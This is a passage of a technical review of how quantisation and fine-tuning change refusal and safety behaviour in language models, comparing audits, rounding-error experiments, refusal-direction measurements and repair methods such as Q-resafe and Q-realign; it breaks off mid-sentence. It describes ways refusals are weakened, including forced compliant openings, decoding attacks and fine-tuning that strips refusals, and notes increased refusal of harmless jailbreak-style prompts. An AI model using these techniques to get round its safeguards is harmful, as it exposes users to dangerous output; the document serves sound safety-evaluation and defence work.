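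The paper doesn't state which chat template each program applied or what calibration text went into the AWQ and GPTQ builds. A missing template could explain much of any drop in refusals. Without the markers that open the assistant's turn, a model may treat a request as text to continue instead of responding as an assistant, and it would then refuse less often at any precision.

Two of the results fit this explanation. Llama-3.2-1B's quality score rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ. Rounding has no obvious way to improve a small model that much, but a different answer format could easily change how closely its answers match the references. The Phi-2 result also fits, because Microsoft released Phi-2 as a base model, without the preference training that usually teaches refusal, so its refusals are likely to depend heavily on how a program presents the request.

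Judge error is a less likely cause. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9%. All ten of the hidden or nearly hidden dangers stayed in the same category. But both judges labelled the same answers, so the second could not have exposed a template fault.

Other audits found much smaller effects from the same methods. Kaya tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks. The AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often than the original, a difference well within chance, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. In Kadadekar's builds of the same model, refusal rates fell by more than 20 points. The prompts and quantising software differed, so Kaya's results don't prove the larger figures wrong, but those figures are better read as results for specific builds made with specific software than as a property of AWQ or GPTQ.

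The audit's main point holds even if a missing template caused the losses, because the quality scores did not show the problem and a company could easily make the same mistake. Two GGUF builds also had refusal losses that the quality scores did not show, although the software was apparently the same for all the GGUF builds. Llama-3.2-1B in Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points of refusal, and Qwen2.5-7B in Q2_K lost 12.3. Across the whole audit, each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

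### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested fewer models but controlled the comparison more tightly. The study compares quantised versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit versions. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules in advance. The main 4-bit format uses mlx-lm's plain rounding in groups of 64 weights.

Kaya used two kinds of test. In the *free start*, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the beginning. In the *forced start*, the software wrote the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued it. Refusal is weaker in the forced start because the first few tokens of a reply mostly determine whether a model refuses. The table shows how many percentage points more often the 4-bit build complied than the original.

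| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak requests at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit build refused 54 requests that the original had fulfilled and fulfilled 13 that the original had refused. An 8-bit build showed no such change.

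Rounding may not have made this model safer. Kaya also tried 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and refusals of those rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The 4-bit model seems to refuse jailbreak-style writing more often without being better at recognising harm. This comparison wasn't planned in advance and rests on 22 prompts where the two versions differed, so it needs repeating.

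Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction. With a compliant reply already begun (the forced start), it continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases at 4 bits and 18.0% at 16 bits, according to the automatic judge. When Kaya labelled a sample blind, the increase was 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). The 4-bit build also refused fewer harmless requests, 19.6% against 26.0%, though that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction. Kaya needed both tests to detect the changes, because Qwen2.5-3B looked unchanged with the free start and Llama looked unchanged with the forced start.

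Q4_K_M produced neither shift. Compliance fell by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start and rose by 2.5 points for Llama in the free start, but both intervals include zero. Labels changed on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama, but the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Using more bits per weight doesn't explain this, because an mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight complied 4.1 points more often than the original.

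This is the best direct evidence on Q4_K_M and refusal, but it is limited. Kaya tested the format only in the two settings where the default build had shifted, and made the files without an importance matrix. For Llama, the interval runs from −0.8 to +6.0, so a modest increase in compliance is still possible.

### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

Refusal might be so delicate that any change to the weights as big as 4-bit rounding disturbs it in the same way. Or the effect might depend on exactly which weights go up and which go down. Kaya separated these possibilities by building models with artificial errors as large as the real one:

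1. For each quantised matrix W, compute the rounding error E, which is the decoded 4-bit matrix minus W.
2. Add E to the 16-bit weights. This should behave like the real 4-bit build, and so checks the method.
3. Subtract E instead. This *mirror* build has errors of exactly the same size with every sign reversed.
4. Shuffle E within each group of 64 weights, so that the same errors fall on different weights.
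5. Replace E with random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same total amount.
6. Add half of E, and then twice E.

With four weights, the errors might look like this:

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 0.007 | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.009 |
| Mirror | −0.007 | 0.003 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled | −0.009 | 0.007 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
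| Gaussian | 0.008 | −0.006 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Half | 0.0035 | −0.0015 | 0.0025 | −0.0045 |

The first four rows have the same norm, 0.0128.

A first-order approximation shows what to expect. If *g*ⱼ is the sensitivity of the compliance rate to weight *j*, and *e*ⱼ is the error on that weight, then

change in compliance ≈ Σ *g*ⱼ*e*ⱼ

Reversing every error reverses the change, and halving the errors halves it. Random errors are unrelated to *g*, so their effects should scatter on both sides of zero and average out. If only the size of the errors mattered, the mirror, shuffled and Gaussian builds would all shift the same way as the real one.

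The results, in points of compliance, were:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
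| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B matches the approximation closely. The six random builds average +0.4, the mirror build shifts in the opposite direction from the real build, and the effect grows with the dose. Neither mirror result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real build's result. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific pattern of the rounding error.

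The evidence is less clear for Llama. Its three shuffled builds average −4.8, nearly half of the real shift, and the real and mirror builds together average −3.3, which is the part that doesn't depend on the sign of the error. Another of Kaya's results is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. MXFP4 made Llama 16.0 points less compliant, although its error is almost unrelated to the default format's (the median cosine between them is 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common). If only the error pattern mattered, two unrelated patterns would be unlikely to produce such large shifts in the same direction. Some kinds of rounding may make Llama more likely to refuse, in addition to the effect of the particular error, but six random builds are too few to tell.

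Kaya also cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared real 4-bit error with random noise using only the model's first token. Random noise predicted fewer changes than 4-bit rounding caused, and the refusals that were lost were the weakest ones in the original model. The second finding matches the work on margins, where uncertain answers changed first.

The result for the half-strength Llama build may be the most useful one for someone choosing a file, because few people would investigate such a small change in perplexity. The build's loss on reference answers rose by only 0.005 per token, which raises perplexity by about half a per cent, yet the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

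The experiment also affects how to interpret a safe result for Q4_K_M, because different publishers' Q4_K_M files of the same model are rarely identical and each is likely to have its own rounding error. Kaya's result therefore supports Q4_K_M as a reasonable first choice, but it doesn't show that other files with the same name are safe.

### The refusal direction

Researchers have looked inside models for an explanation. Arditi and colleagues (2024), on whose work Kaya builds, found that a single direction largely controls refusal in many chat models. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. Averaging *h* over harmful requests and subtracting its average over harmless ones gives the refusal direction, *r*:

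*r* = mean(*h*, harmful) − mean(*h*, harmless)

Removing this component from the model's calculations largely stops it refusing.

Quantisation barely rotates the refusal direction. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found cosines above 0.99 between the original model's direction and those of 8-bit and AWQ builds. Kadadekar found cosines above 0.97, an angle of at most 14 degrees, in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost more than 60 points of refusal, and the cosine did not predict which builds were dangerous. In a separate check, the neurons most active on harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was also true in harmless builds.

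The cosine compares the direction itself. It doesn't tell us how far along that direction a given request lands, which is the projection:

projection = *h* · *r* / |*r*|

Kaya also measured this projection. Under a forced start, it was 0.80 lower in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B than in the original, and under a free start, it was slightly higher in Llama, by 0.13. Both changes fit how the models behaved. But the projection also fell by 0.66 in one of the Gaussian builds of Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.61 in its MXFP4 build, and neither became more compliant. Under a free start, Qwen2.5-3B's projection fell even further, by 1.42, although its behaviour hadn't shifted. In Llama's double-strength build, which refused the most, the projection moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

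Prosvirnin and colleagues instead looked at which words a model was internally closest to producing just before it began its answer, and counted those related to danger. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more such words than a harmless one with alarming vocabulary, so 0.5 means no recognition of harm and 1 means perfect recognition. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell noticeably, from 0.895 at 16 bits to about 0.854 in NF4, but the share of its answers that a grader called harmful also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

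Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that the main weakness of quantised models is that they comply more often with dangerous prompts. Their internal measurements suggest this, but in their behavioural tests, the NF4 build of each of the six models gave harmful answers no more often than the original. Internal measurements may eventually explain why a build changed, but for now they can't replace reading its answers.

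### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how people count changes in refusal. Li, Huang and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful prompts and reported how many answers changed between refusal and compliance, and how many refusals the 4-bit version lost. The second figure, which they call safety erosion, cannot be negative. Subtracting it from the first gives the number of refusals gained, assuming that both are shares of the same 100 prompts.

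| Model, NF4 | Changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

On this reading, refusals rose or stayed level in five of the six models. Chance could easily produce every net change except the gain in Llama-3.2-1B. The study's evidence for systematic erosion mostly shows that borderline answers change in both directions. The ten refusals that Phi-3.5-mini lost aren't a general weakening of refusal, but a company may still care about them, since a user who finds one of those prompts gets a harmful answer.

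Counted this way, the results agree fairly well with those of Prosvirnin and colleagues. In the four of their models that had not been given extra safety training or deliberately altered to stop refusing, NF4 changed the share of harmful answers by at most 1.6 percentage points, and refusals rose by 0.4 to 3.5 points.

Models also respond differently to the same method. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared three 4-bit methods on Llama-3.1-8B (the router company's model) and Mistral-7B. The methods were AWQ; QUIK, which leaves some important values unrounded; and QuIP#, which encodes weights in small groups instead of one at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge considered safe across 1,067 difficult questions.

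| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 93.2 | 76.4 |
| QuIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK was the safest quantisation method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five people with linguistics degrees also labelled Llama's answers and found 7.8% unsafe with QUIK and 7.4% at 16 bits, so the finding that QUIK barely changed Llama's safety doesn't depend on an automatic judge. An audit that tested QUIK only on Llama would find no problem and miss the safety loss of more than 8 points on Mistral.

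None of these audits tested the router company's exact combination of Llama-3.1-8B and Q4_K_M. The nearest results vary by method but suggest that large losses are unlikely. They show a gain of two refusals in 100 with NF4, no change with QUIK, and losses of 3.6 points with AWQ and 8.6 points with QuIP#.

Small models can also become incoherent at 4 bits. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The share it fulfilled rose from 56.7% at 16 bits to 77.6% in INT4, a plain 4-bit format. But 42% of the INT4 answers were repetitive nonsense, against 3% of the 16-bit answers, and the model's score on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. A judge may count a rambling answer as compliance because it contains no refusal. With AWQ, the same model fulfilled only 3.6 percentage points more requests than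 the original. Its NF4 build in Prosvirnin and colleagues' test didn't become more harmful, so the problem was the INT4 build rather than 4-bit precision itself.

Qwen3-4B stayed mostly coherent, and the measured change in fulfilment varied with the judge and test set-up. With one judge and 300 requests, Agnihotri and colleagues found that INT4 raised fulfilment from 14.7% to 19.0%, which could easily be chance. In a separate run of 426 requests with the benchmark's own judge, fulfilment rose from 35.9% to 44.1%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Kaya found a smaller increase of 3.8 points for a later version of the same model. Plain 4-bit rounding therefore seems likely to make this model refuse modestly less often. AWQ instead lowered fulfilment by 3.7 points.

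Studies measure refusal in widely different ways. Li, Huang and colleagues looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal" in the first 64 tokens, so a helpful answer with a warning would count as a refusal. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses a classifier trained on human labels and averages three random runs. Multiple-choice tests can miss refusal entirely, because a model can recognise the safe option and still give unsafe answers. Kharinaev and colleagues included a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had been edited to rarely refuse. On SafetyBench, which asks models to choose the safe option from a list, it scored 73.9%, the same as the original. On the open questions, 63% of its answers were safe, compared with 93% of the original's.

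Decoding can also make results differ between runs. Prasad and Pal argue that safety evaluations usually treat precision and temperature as fixed implementation details, although people who run models change both. Kaya sampled answers twice from the same 16-bit Llama at a temperature of 0.7, and the labels differed on 18.9% of prompts. Between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, they differed on 19.4%. It would be hard to tell a change in precision from an ordinary rerun in an audit that samples one answer per prompt. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that rounding the keys and values stored during a conversation can also remove refusals, even if the weights stay the same.

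Rounding can also damage a model's ability to follow the conversation format. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of its answers to harmless prompts. No other build that Kaya checked did this. The fault remained when Kaya ran the same weights expanded to 16 bits, so the rounded weights caused it, not the program running them. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) studied chat format in GGUF builds by starting the model's turn with a compliant opening. According to Kaya, the failures they found at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. That is a reason for caution with very low precision on phones, but it is little evidence about Q4_K_M on an 8B model.

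### Truthfulness and bias

Fewer audits report on truthfulness and social bias, and the changes at 4 bits are mostly small. Agnihotri and colleagues used TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. They also measured how often Qwen3-4B went along with requests to deceive. Each test had 300 items, and the figures are percentages.

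| Version of Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA, accuracy | BBQ, accuracy | Complied with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 51.5 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| INT8 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| AWQ | 50.3 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| INT4 | 51.9 | 39.0 | 53.7 |

The truthfulness and bias scores moved by no more than 3 points, small enough to be chance in samples of this size. The 11-point rise in deception under INT4 is about 2.7 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent, so it is probably real. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the deceptive requests are subtler than those in SORRY-Bench and often morally grey, so the model's decisions about them may be less firm. They ran each test once and gave no confidence intervals.

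Kharinaev and colleagues found a similar spread on SafetyBench's questions about unfairness and bias. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9% both at 16 bits and with AWQ, 70.9% with QUIK and 64.3% with QuIP#. They also cite earlier work on Qwen chat models in which social biases hardly changed after quantisation, while truthfulness fell sharply only with GPTQ at 2 bits. Kurt's Q4_K_M build of the router company's model lost 0.3 points on TruthfulQA.

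Like SafetyBench, most of these tests score the model's preference among fixed answers rather than its own written answers, so they can miss failures in the text it generates. In INT4, Qwen3-1.7B produced nonsense in 42% of its answers to SORRY-Bench, yet its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.9% to 48.8%.

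## Refusal in fine-tuned models, and attempts to restore it during quantisation

The audits of 4-bit quantisation mostly tested models whose refusal behaviour had not been changed since release. The router company's model had already been fine-tuned, which changed its weights before quantisation. If the quantised model helps a customer break into a neighbour's network, the fine-tuning adapter is at least as likely to be the cause as the quantisation.

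### Refusal loss from harmless training data

Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can begin to comply with them after further training on ordinary, harmless examples. The paper is the best-known early demonstration of this effect.

Later measurements differ on the size of the effect. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers. They tested the original and fine-tuned models on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The original model fulfilled none of them, and the fine-tuned one fulfilled 3.07%, which is consistent with 16 of 520 requests.

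*Q-resafe* reports much higher figures for the same model. After one pass of training on harmless UltraChat conversations, the model's 4-bit versions fulfilled between 16.9% and 42.3% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. But these versions had been quantised as well as trained, and the test used a system prompt that told the model always to carry out the user's instructions. Neither result reliably predicts how a different model trained on support chats would behave.

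The kind of training data seems to matter too. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, film-review sentences (SST-2) and maths problems (GSM8K), apparently with one harmful example in every ten. The resulting models fulfilled 44.2%, 56.5% and 21.5% of harmful requests, respectively. A company's chat logs could contain a few unnoticed harmful exchanges, so they are worth searching before training.

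A cleaner test would use task data with nothing harmful in it, so that any loss of refusal must come from ordinary task training. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) includes such a test. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the router company's starting model, and Gemma-2-2B, each on GSM8K alone, and then runs safety benchmarks. The paper's main results come from a different experiment, which used a few harmful training examples, so they can't show what training on support chats would do.

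People can also remove a model's refusals on purpose with very little fine-tuning, so anyone who downloads another person's fine-tune should test its refusals, regardless of its description.

### Why ordinary examples weaken refusal

Fine-tuning on support chats trains the model to predict the support staff's answers. If the chats contain no harmful requests, the training loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to such requests. Training can therefore make the model more willing to help with everything, including harmful requests, if that lowers the loss on router questions.

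The first few tokens of a reply mostly determine whether the model refuses, as in Kaya's forced start. Nearly every support answer opens helpfully, so training on these answers makes helpful openings more likely.

A made-up example shows which refusals would go first. Suppose that training lowers the log-odds of a refusing opening by 2 for every harmful request:

| Chance of a refusing opening before training | After training |
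|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 72% |
| 70% | 24% |

The models still refuse the most blatantly harmful requests almost every time, but they don't refuse most borderline ones. A test with only blatant requests could therefore miss most of the damage to refusal behaviour.

Another proposed explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights, which training can easily disturb. *Q-resafe* assumes this, but its results only partly support it. When the method could update only the 20% of weights it ranked as most important for safety, the repaired model still fulfilled 13.9% of harmful requests. Reducing that to 1.8% required updating 60% of the weights, which is too many to call a small part, although the weights that matter may well be unevenly spread.

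Tan and colleagues found further evidence in the models' activations. In the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, activations for harmful and harmless requests were far apart after the first few layers, and those for harmful requests formed a tight cluster. After training on harmless Alpaca data, the two groups moved closer together and began to overlap, and the harmful cluster spread out.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured how much of a training update falls within the directions that control refusal. If Δ*h* is the change in a layer's activations and P projects it onto those directions, their interference score is

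‖PΔ*h*‖ / ‖Δ*h*‖

If there were only two dimensions and the first controlled refusal, an update of (3, 4) would have a score of 3/5, or 0.6. In the experiment, the score rose during training as the model began to comply more often. However, the experiment used harmful training examples, which directly weaken refusal. Training on support chats might interfere with it much less.

### What quantisation adds

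*Q-resafe* is the study most often cited for the claim that quantisation weakens safety. It tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 8 and 4 bits with four methods, of which only AWQ rounds without training. AQLM compresses the weights and then fine-tunes the result, LLM-QAT updates all the weights through quantisation-aware training, and QLoRA trains only an adapter. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, after training on harmless UltraChat data.

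| Method | Llama, 8 bits | Llama, 4 bits | Gemma, 8 bits | Gemma, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

Without the harmless training, the 16-bit models scored 0.3% (Llama) and 9.2% (Gemma). The table has no results for 16-bit models with that training, so readers can't separate the effect of training from that of rounding. The amount of training is also unclear, since the paper describes the data as ten UltraChat samples in one place and as the UltraChat_200k set in another.

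Rounding errors are about 17 times as large at 4 bits as at 8, yet going from 8 to 4 bits raised the attack success rate by at most 2.3 points. If rounding had caused most of the increase over the original models, the 4-bit versions should have had much higher rates than the 8-bit ones. Training, or some difference in the test set-up, is a more plausible main cause. Rounding clearly matters more below 4 bits. With QLoRA, Llama's rate rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2 bits.

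The paper does have 16-bit controls for the models it trained on harmful examples. The 4-bit versions complied more often than those controls in most comparisons, but the 8-bit versions' compliance rates were usually only a few points lower than those of the 4-bit versions. This again suggests that something other than rounding error was involved.

AWQ needs a separate comparison. The paper's headline figure for Llama is a rise from 0.3% to 42.4%, but the two numbers come from different tests. The second comes from a *decoding attack*, which varies the temperature and other sampling settings to find ones that weaken refusal. With the same six settings for every version, the average attack success rates were:

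| Model | 16 bits | AWQ, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7 | 15.8 | 15.9 |

Quantisation is therefore associated with an increase of about 12 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma, not 42. Even these increases are hard to attribute to rounding, because 8-bit AWQ did nearly as much harm as 4-bit AWQ. In Kaya's experiment, by contrast, halving the rounding error roughly halved the change in behaviour.

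There is still good reason to expect fine-tuning and rounding to interact, because rounding mostly flips uncertain answers and fine-tuning may leave more refusals uncertain. Suppose the original model refuses 100 harmful requests, each with a lead of three standard deviations of the rounding error. By the formula for flips, rounding would reverse about 0.1 of them. Suppose that after fine-tuning the model refuses 80 and fulfils 20, all with a lead of only one standard deviation. Rounding would then reverse about 13 refusals and 3 fulfilments, for a net loss of about 10 refusals.

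That calculation uses invented margins, and real rounding errors can also push refusals in one direction. Checking it requires testing both the original and the fine-tuned model at both precisions. None of the studies in this section measured a harmlessly fine-tuned model at Q4_K_M, or tested any other GGUF format. The router company will therefore have to measure the combined effect of fine-tuning and quantisation on its own build.

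### Q-resafe's safety patch

The repair in *Q-resafe* is a short round of training on the quantised model. For each prompt *x* in a calibration set, the 16-bit model and the quantised model both write an answer. The method labels the 16-bit model's answer as preferred (*y*₊) and the other as rejected (*y*₋), so nobody has to write or grade answers by hand. It then trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the loss

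L = −ln σ( β ln[ π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ] − β ln[ π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ] )

Here π₀ is the quantised model before the repair, π is the model during the repair, and σ is the logistic function. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

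The method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, then ranks the weights by the size of the product, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It updates only the top-ranked weights and redoes the ranking at intervals. It stores the updates in the same low-precision format as the rest of the model.

The table shows results for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat with different shares of its weights allowed to change. MT-Bench scores answer quality from 1 to 10.

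| Weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Selecting weights saves time, but the table doesn't support the claim that it protects quality, because MT-Bench improved as the method changed more weights. Most of the safety gain seems to come from the preference training, because ordinary DPO on the QLoRA model reached 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe, although it took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2.

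General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the repaired Llama won 69.7% of the time, against 71.4% for the 16-bit original. Neither benchmark measures over-refusal, so the repaired model may also have begun to decline harmless requests undetected.

The router company would need to change the recipe's source of "preferred" answers to harmful prompts. Its own 16-bit model may already have stopped refusing some of these prompts, so Meta's original Instruct model is a better source. The company's merged model should still answer the support questions.

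### Q-realign's learned quantisation settings

Tan and colleagues restore refusal while choosing the quantisation settings, without training the weights further. Their method builds on OmniQuant, which learns, for each layer, how far to clip extreme weights and how to rescale channels before rounding.

First, they train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the original, safe model. It takes the activations *h* and computes a score, *w*·*h* + *b*, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. These classifiers were over 90% accurate in every layer. The method then quantises the fine-tuned model with two aims. For harmless prompts, the quantised layer should reproduce the 16-bit layer's output. For harmful prompts, the settings should reduce

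ln(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

which is small when the classifier firmly recognises the request as harmful. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a score of −2 gives 2.13. The learned settings thus push harmful requests back towards the region where the original model refused them.

Calibration used 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory on a 7B model. After harmless Alpaca training, it cut the attack success rate from 3.07% to 0.77% with 8-bit weights and activations. Accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark fell from 48.4% to 47.6%.

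The evidence at 4 bits is more limited. In a test that seems to have used training data with 10% harmful examples, the rate fell from 44.2% to 13.6% with 4-bit weights, and MMLU fell by 2.9 points. The 8-bit version of the same model did better on both measures, with a rate of 8.7% and an MMLU loss of 0.5 points. When Tan and colleagues also cut the activations to 4 bits, the rate dropped to 2.9%, but MMLU fell to 28.4% and the answers became less coherent. They rightly don't count that as an improvement in safety, though a company that tested only harmful prompts might have.

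### Critical weight protection

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* avoids training altogether. It keeps some individual weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest with AWQ. For each weight it computes

score = *I*(safety) − β *I*(general)

where *I* is the average squared gradient of the loss on a set of prompts, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to that weight. The safety prompts come from AdvBench and the general ones from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The method adds a similar score for fairness and protects the weights with the highest totals, 60% of them by default.

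The paper tested the method on models without further fine-tuning. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Test | 16 bits | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, harmful answers | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful answers | 9.7 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| MultiJail in English, safe answers | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| MultiJail in Korean, safe answers | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
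| MultiJail in Arabic, safe answers | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |

The Korean and Arabic gains are suspiciously large. Protecting weights brings the quantised model closer to its 16-bit version, so one would expect its behaviour to fall between that of the 16-bit and unprotected quantised versions. Instead, safe answers in Korean rose to more than four times the 16-bit level. The remaining rounding errors may have made refusal more likely by chance, or the test set-up may have differed between runs. Gemma's result on Do-Not-Answer looks more like the expected pattern. Harmful answers rose from 5.4% to 8.0% with AWQ and fell back to 6.6% with protection.

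General ability held up, according to the paper's AlpacaEval test, but the method gives up much of the saving in memory. If 60% of the weights take 16 bits and the rest take about 4.5, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 11.4 bits

An 8B model with protected weights would need about 11.4 GB, plus a record of which weights are protected, compared with 8.5 GB for Q8_0 and 4.9 GB for Q4_K_M. Protecting only 20% of the weights would lower the average to 6.8 bits per weight, slightly more than Q6_K. At that level, however, Llama scored 73.8% on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions, below both plain AWQ (75.9%) and the 16-bit model (76.5%). These figures suggest that Q8_0 is the better first choice for a company with room for the protected model.

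### A contrastive loss

Quantisers that learn their settings normally do so by matching the outputs of the 16-bit model. In *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, Wee and colleagues (2025) use a contrastive loss, which also compares the quantised model with the pre-trained model from before safety training. The loss is lower when the quantised model's predictions are close to those of the safety-trained model and far from those of the pre-trained one.

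The idea is attractive because it focuses on the differences that safety training made. For the router company, though, the obvious 16-bit model to match is its own fine-tuned one. The loss could then protect the refusals that remain, but it would not push the model to recover those lost in fine-tuning. Using Meta's Instruct model as the target might restore them while weakening the support style.

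### Which repairs work with GGUF

None of these four methods can currently produce a standard Q4_K_M file, because `llama-quantize` computes its own scales and has no option for any of them. A Q4_K super-block also cannot store individual weights at 16 bits. The nearest equivalent to critical weight protection is to keep whole tensors at a higher precision with `--tensor-type`, which is much less selective.

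Expanding a repaired model to 16 bits and converting it to GGUF would round its weights again, which could erase a small safety patch. The company could avoid this by training the patch as a separate adapter over the expanded Q4_K_M weights and loading it with `--lora`. This should work in principle, but none of the papers tests it.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, acts earlier, during fine-tuning. It penalises changes along the refusal directions but not other changes. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled at most 2% of harmful requests even after training on harmful examples, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 67%, compared with 76% for an ordinary LoRA adapter. The method also edits activations while the model runs instead of changing the weights, so there is nothing to merge and llama.cpp has no standard way to load it.

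### Mixing refusals into the training data

The simpler remedy is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data, so that the training loss depends on them. This produces an ordinary adapter, which the company can merge and quantise as before.

The closest evidence comes from the methods Tan and colleagues used for comparison. Lisa trains on the task and on safety data together. PTST trains without a safety prompt and adds one when the model is in use. SafeLoRA adjusts the finished adapter to keep it within directions associated with safety. All figures are percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca.

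| Method | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 5% harmful data | MMLU, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.07 | 40.38 | 48.38 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.50 | 36.73 | 47.06 |
| Lisa | 1.70 | 10.96 | 48.45 |
| PTST | 0.96 | 11.53 | 47.84 |
| Q-realign, 8 bits | 0.77 | 7.88 | 47.61 |

After fine-tuning on harmless data, Q-realign and a safety prompt differ by about one request in 520, too few to show that either is better. Lisa roughly halved the attack success rate with no measurable loss of accuracy, and added 2.2 GPU hours to a training run of 14.5. Q-realign's advantage is clearer when the data contains harmful examples, but the simple methods still remove most of the damage. Lisa isn't quite the same as adding refusals to a dataset, so its results are only a guide to what adding them would achieve.

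For the router company, a sensible first attempt would be:

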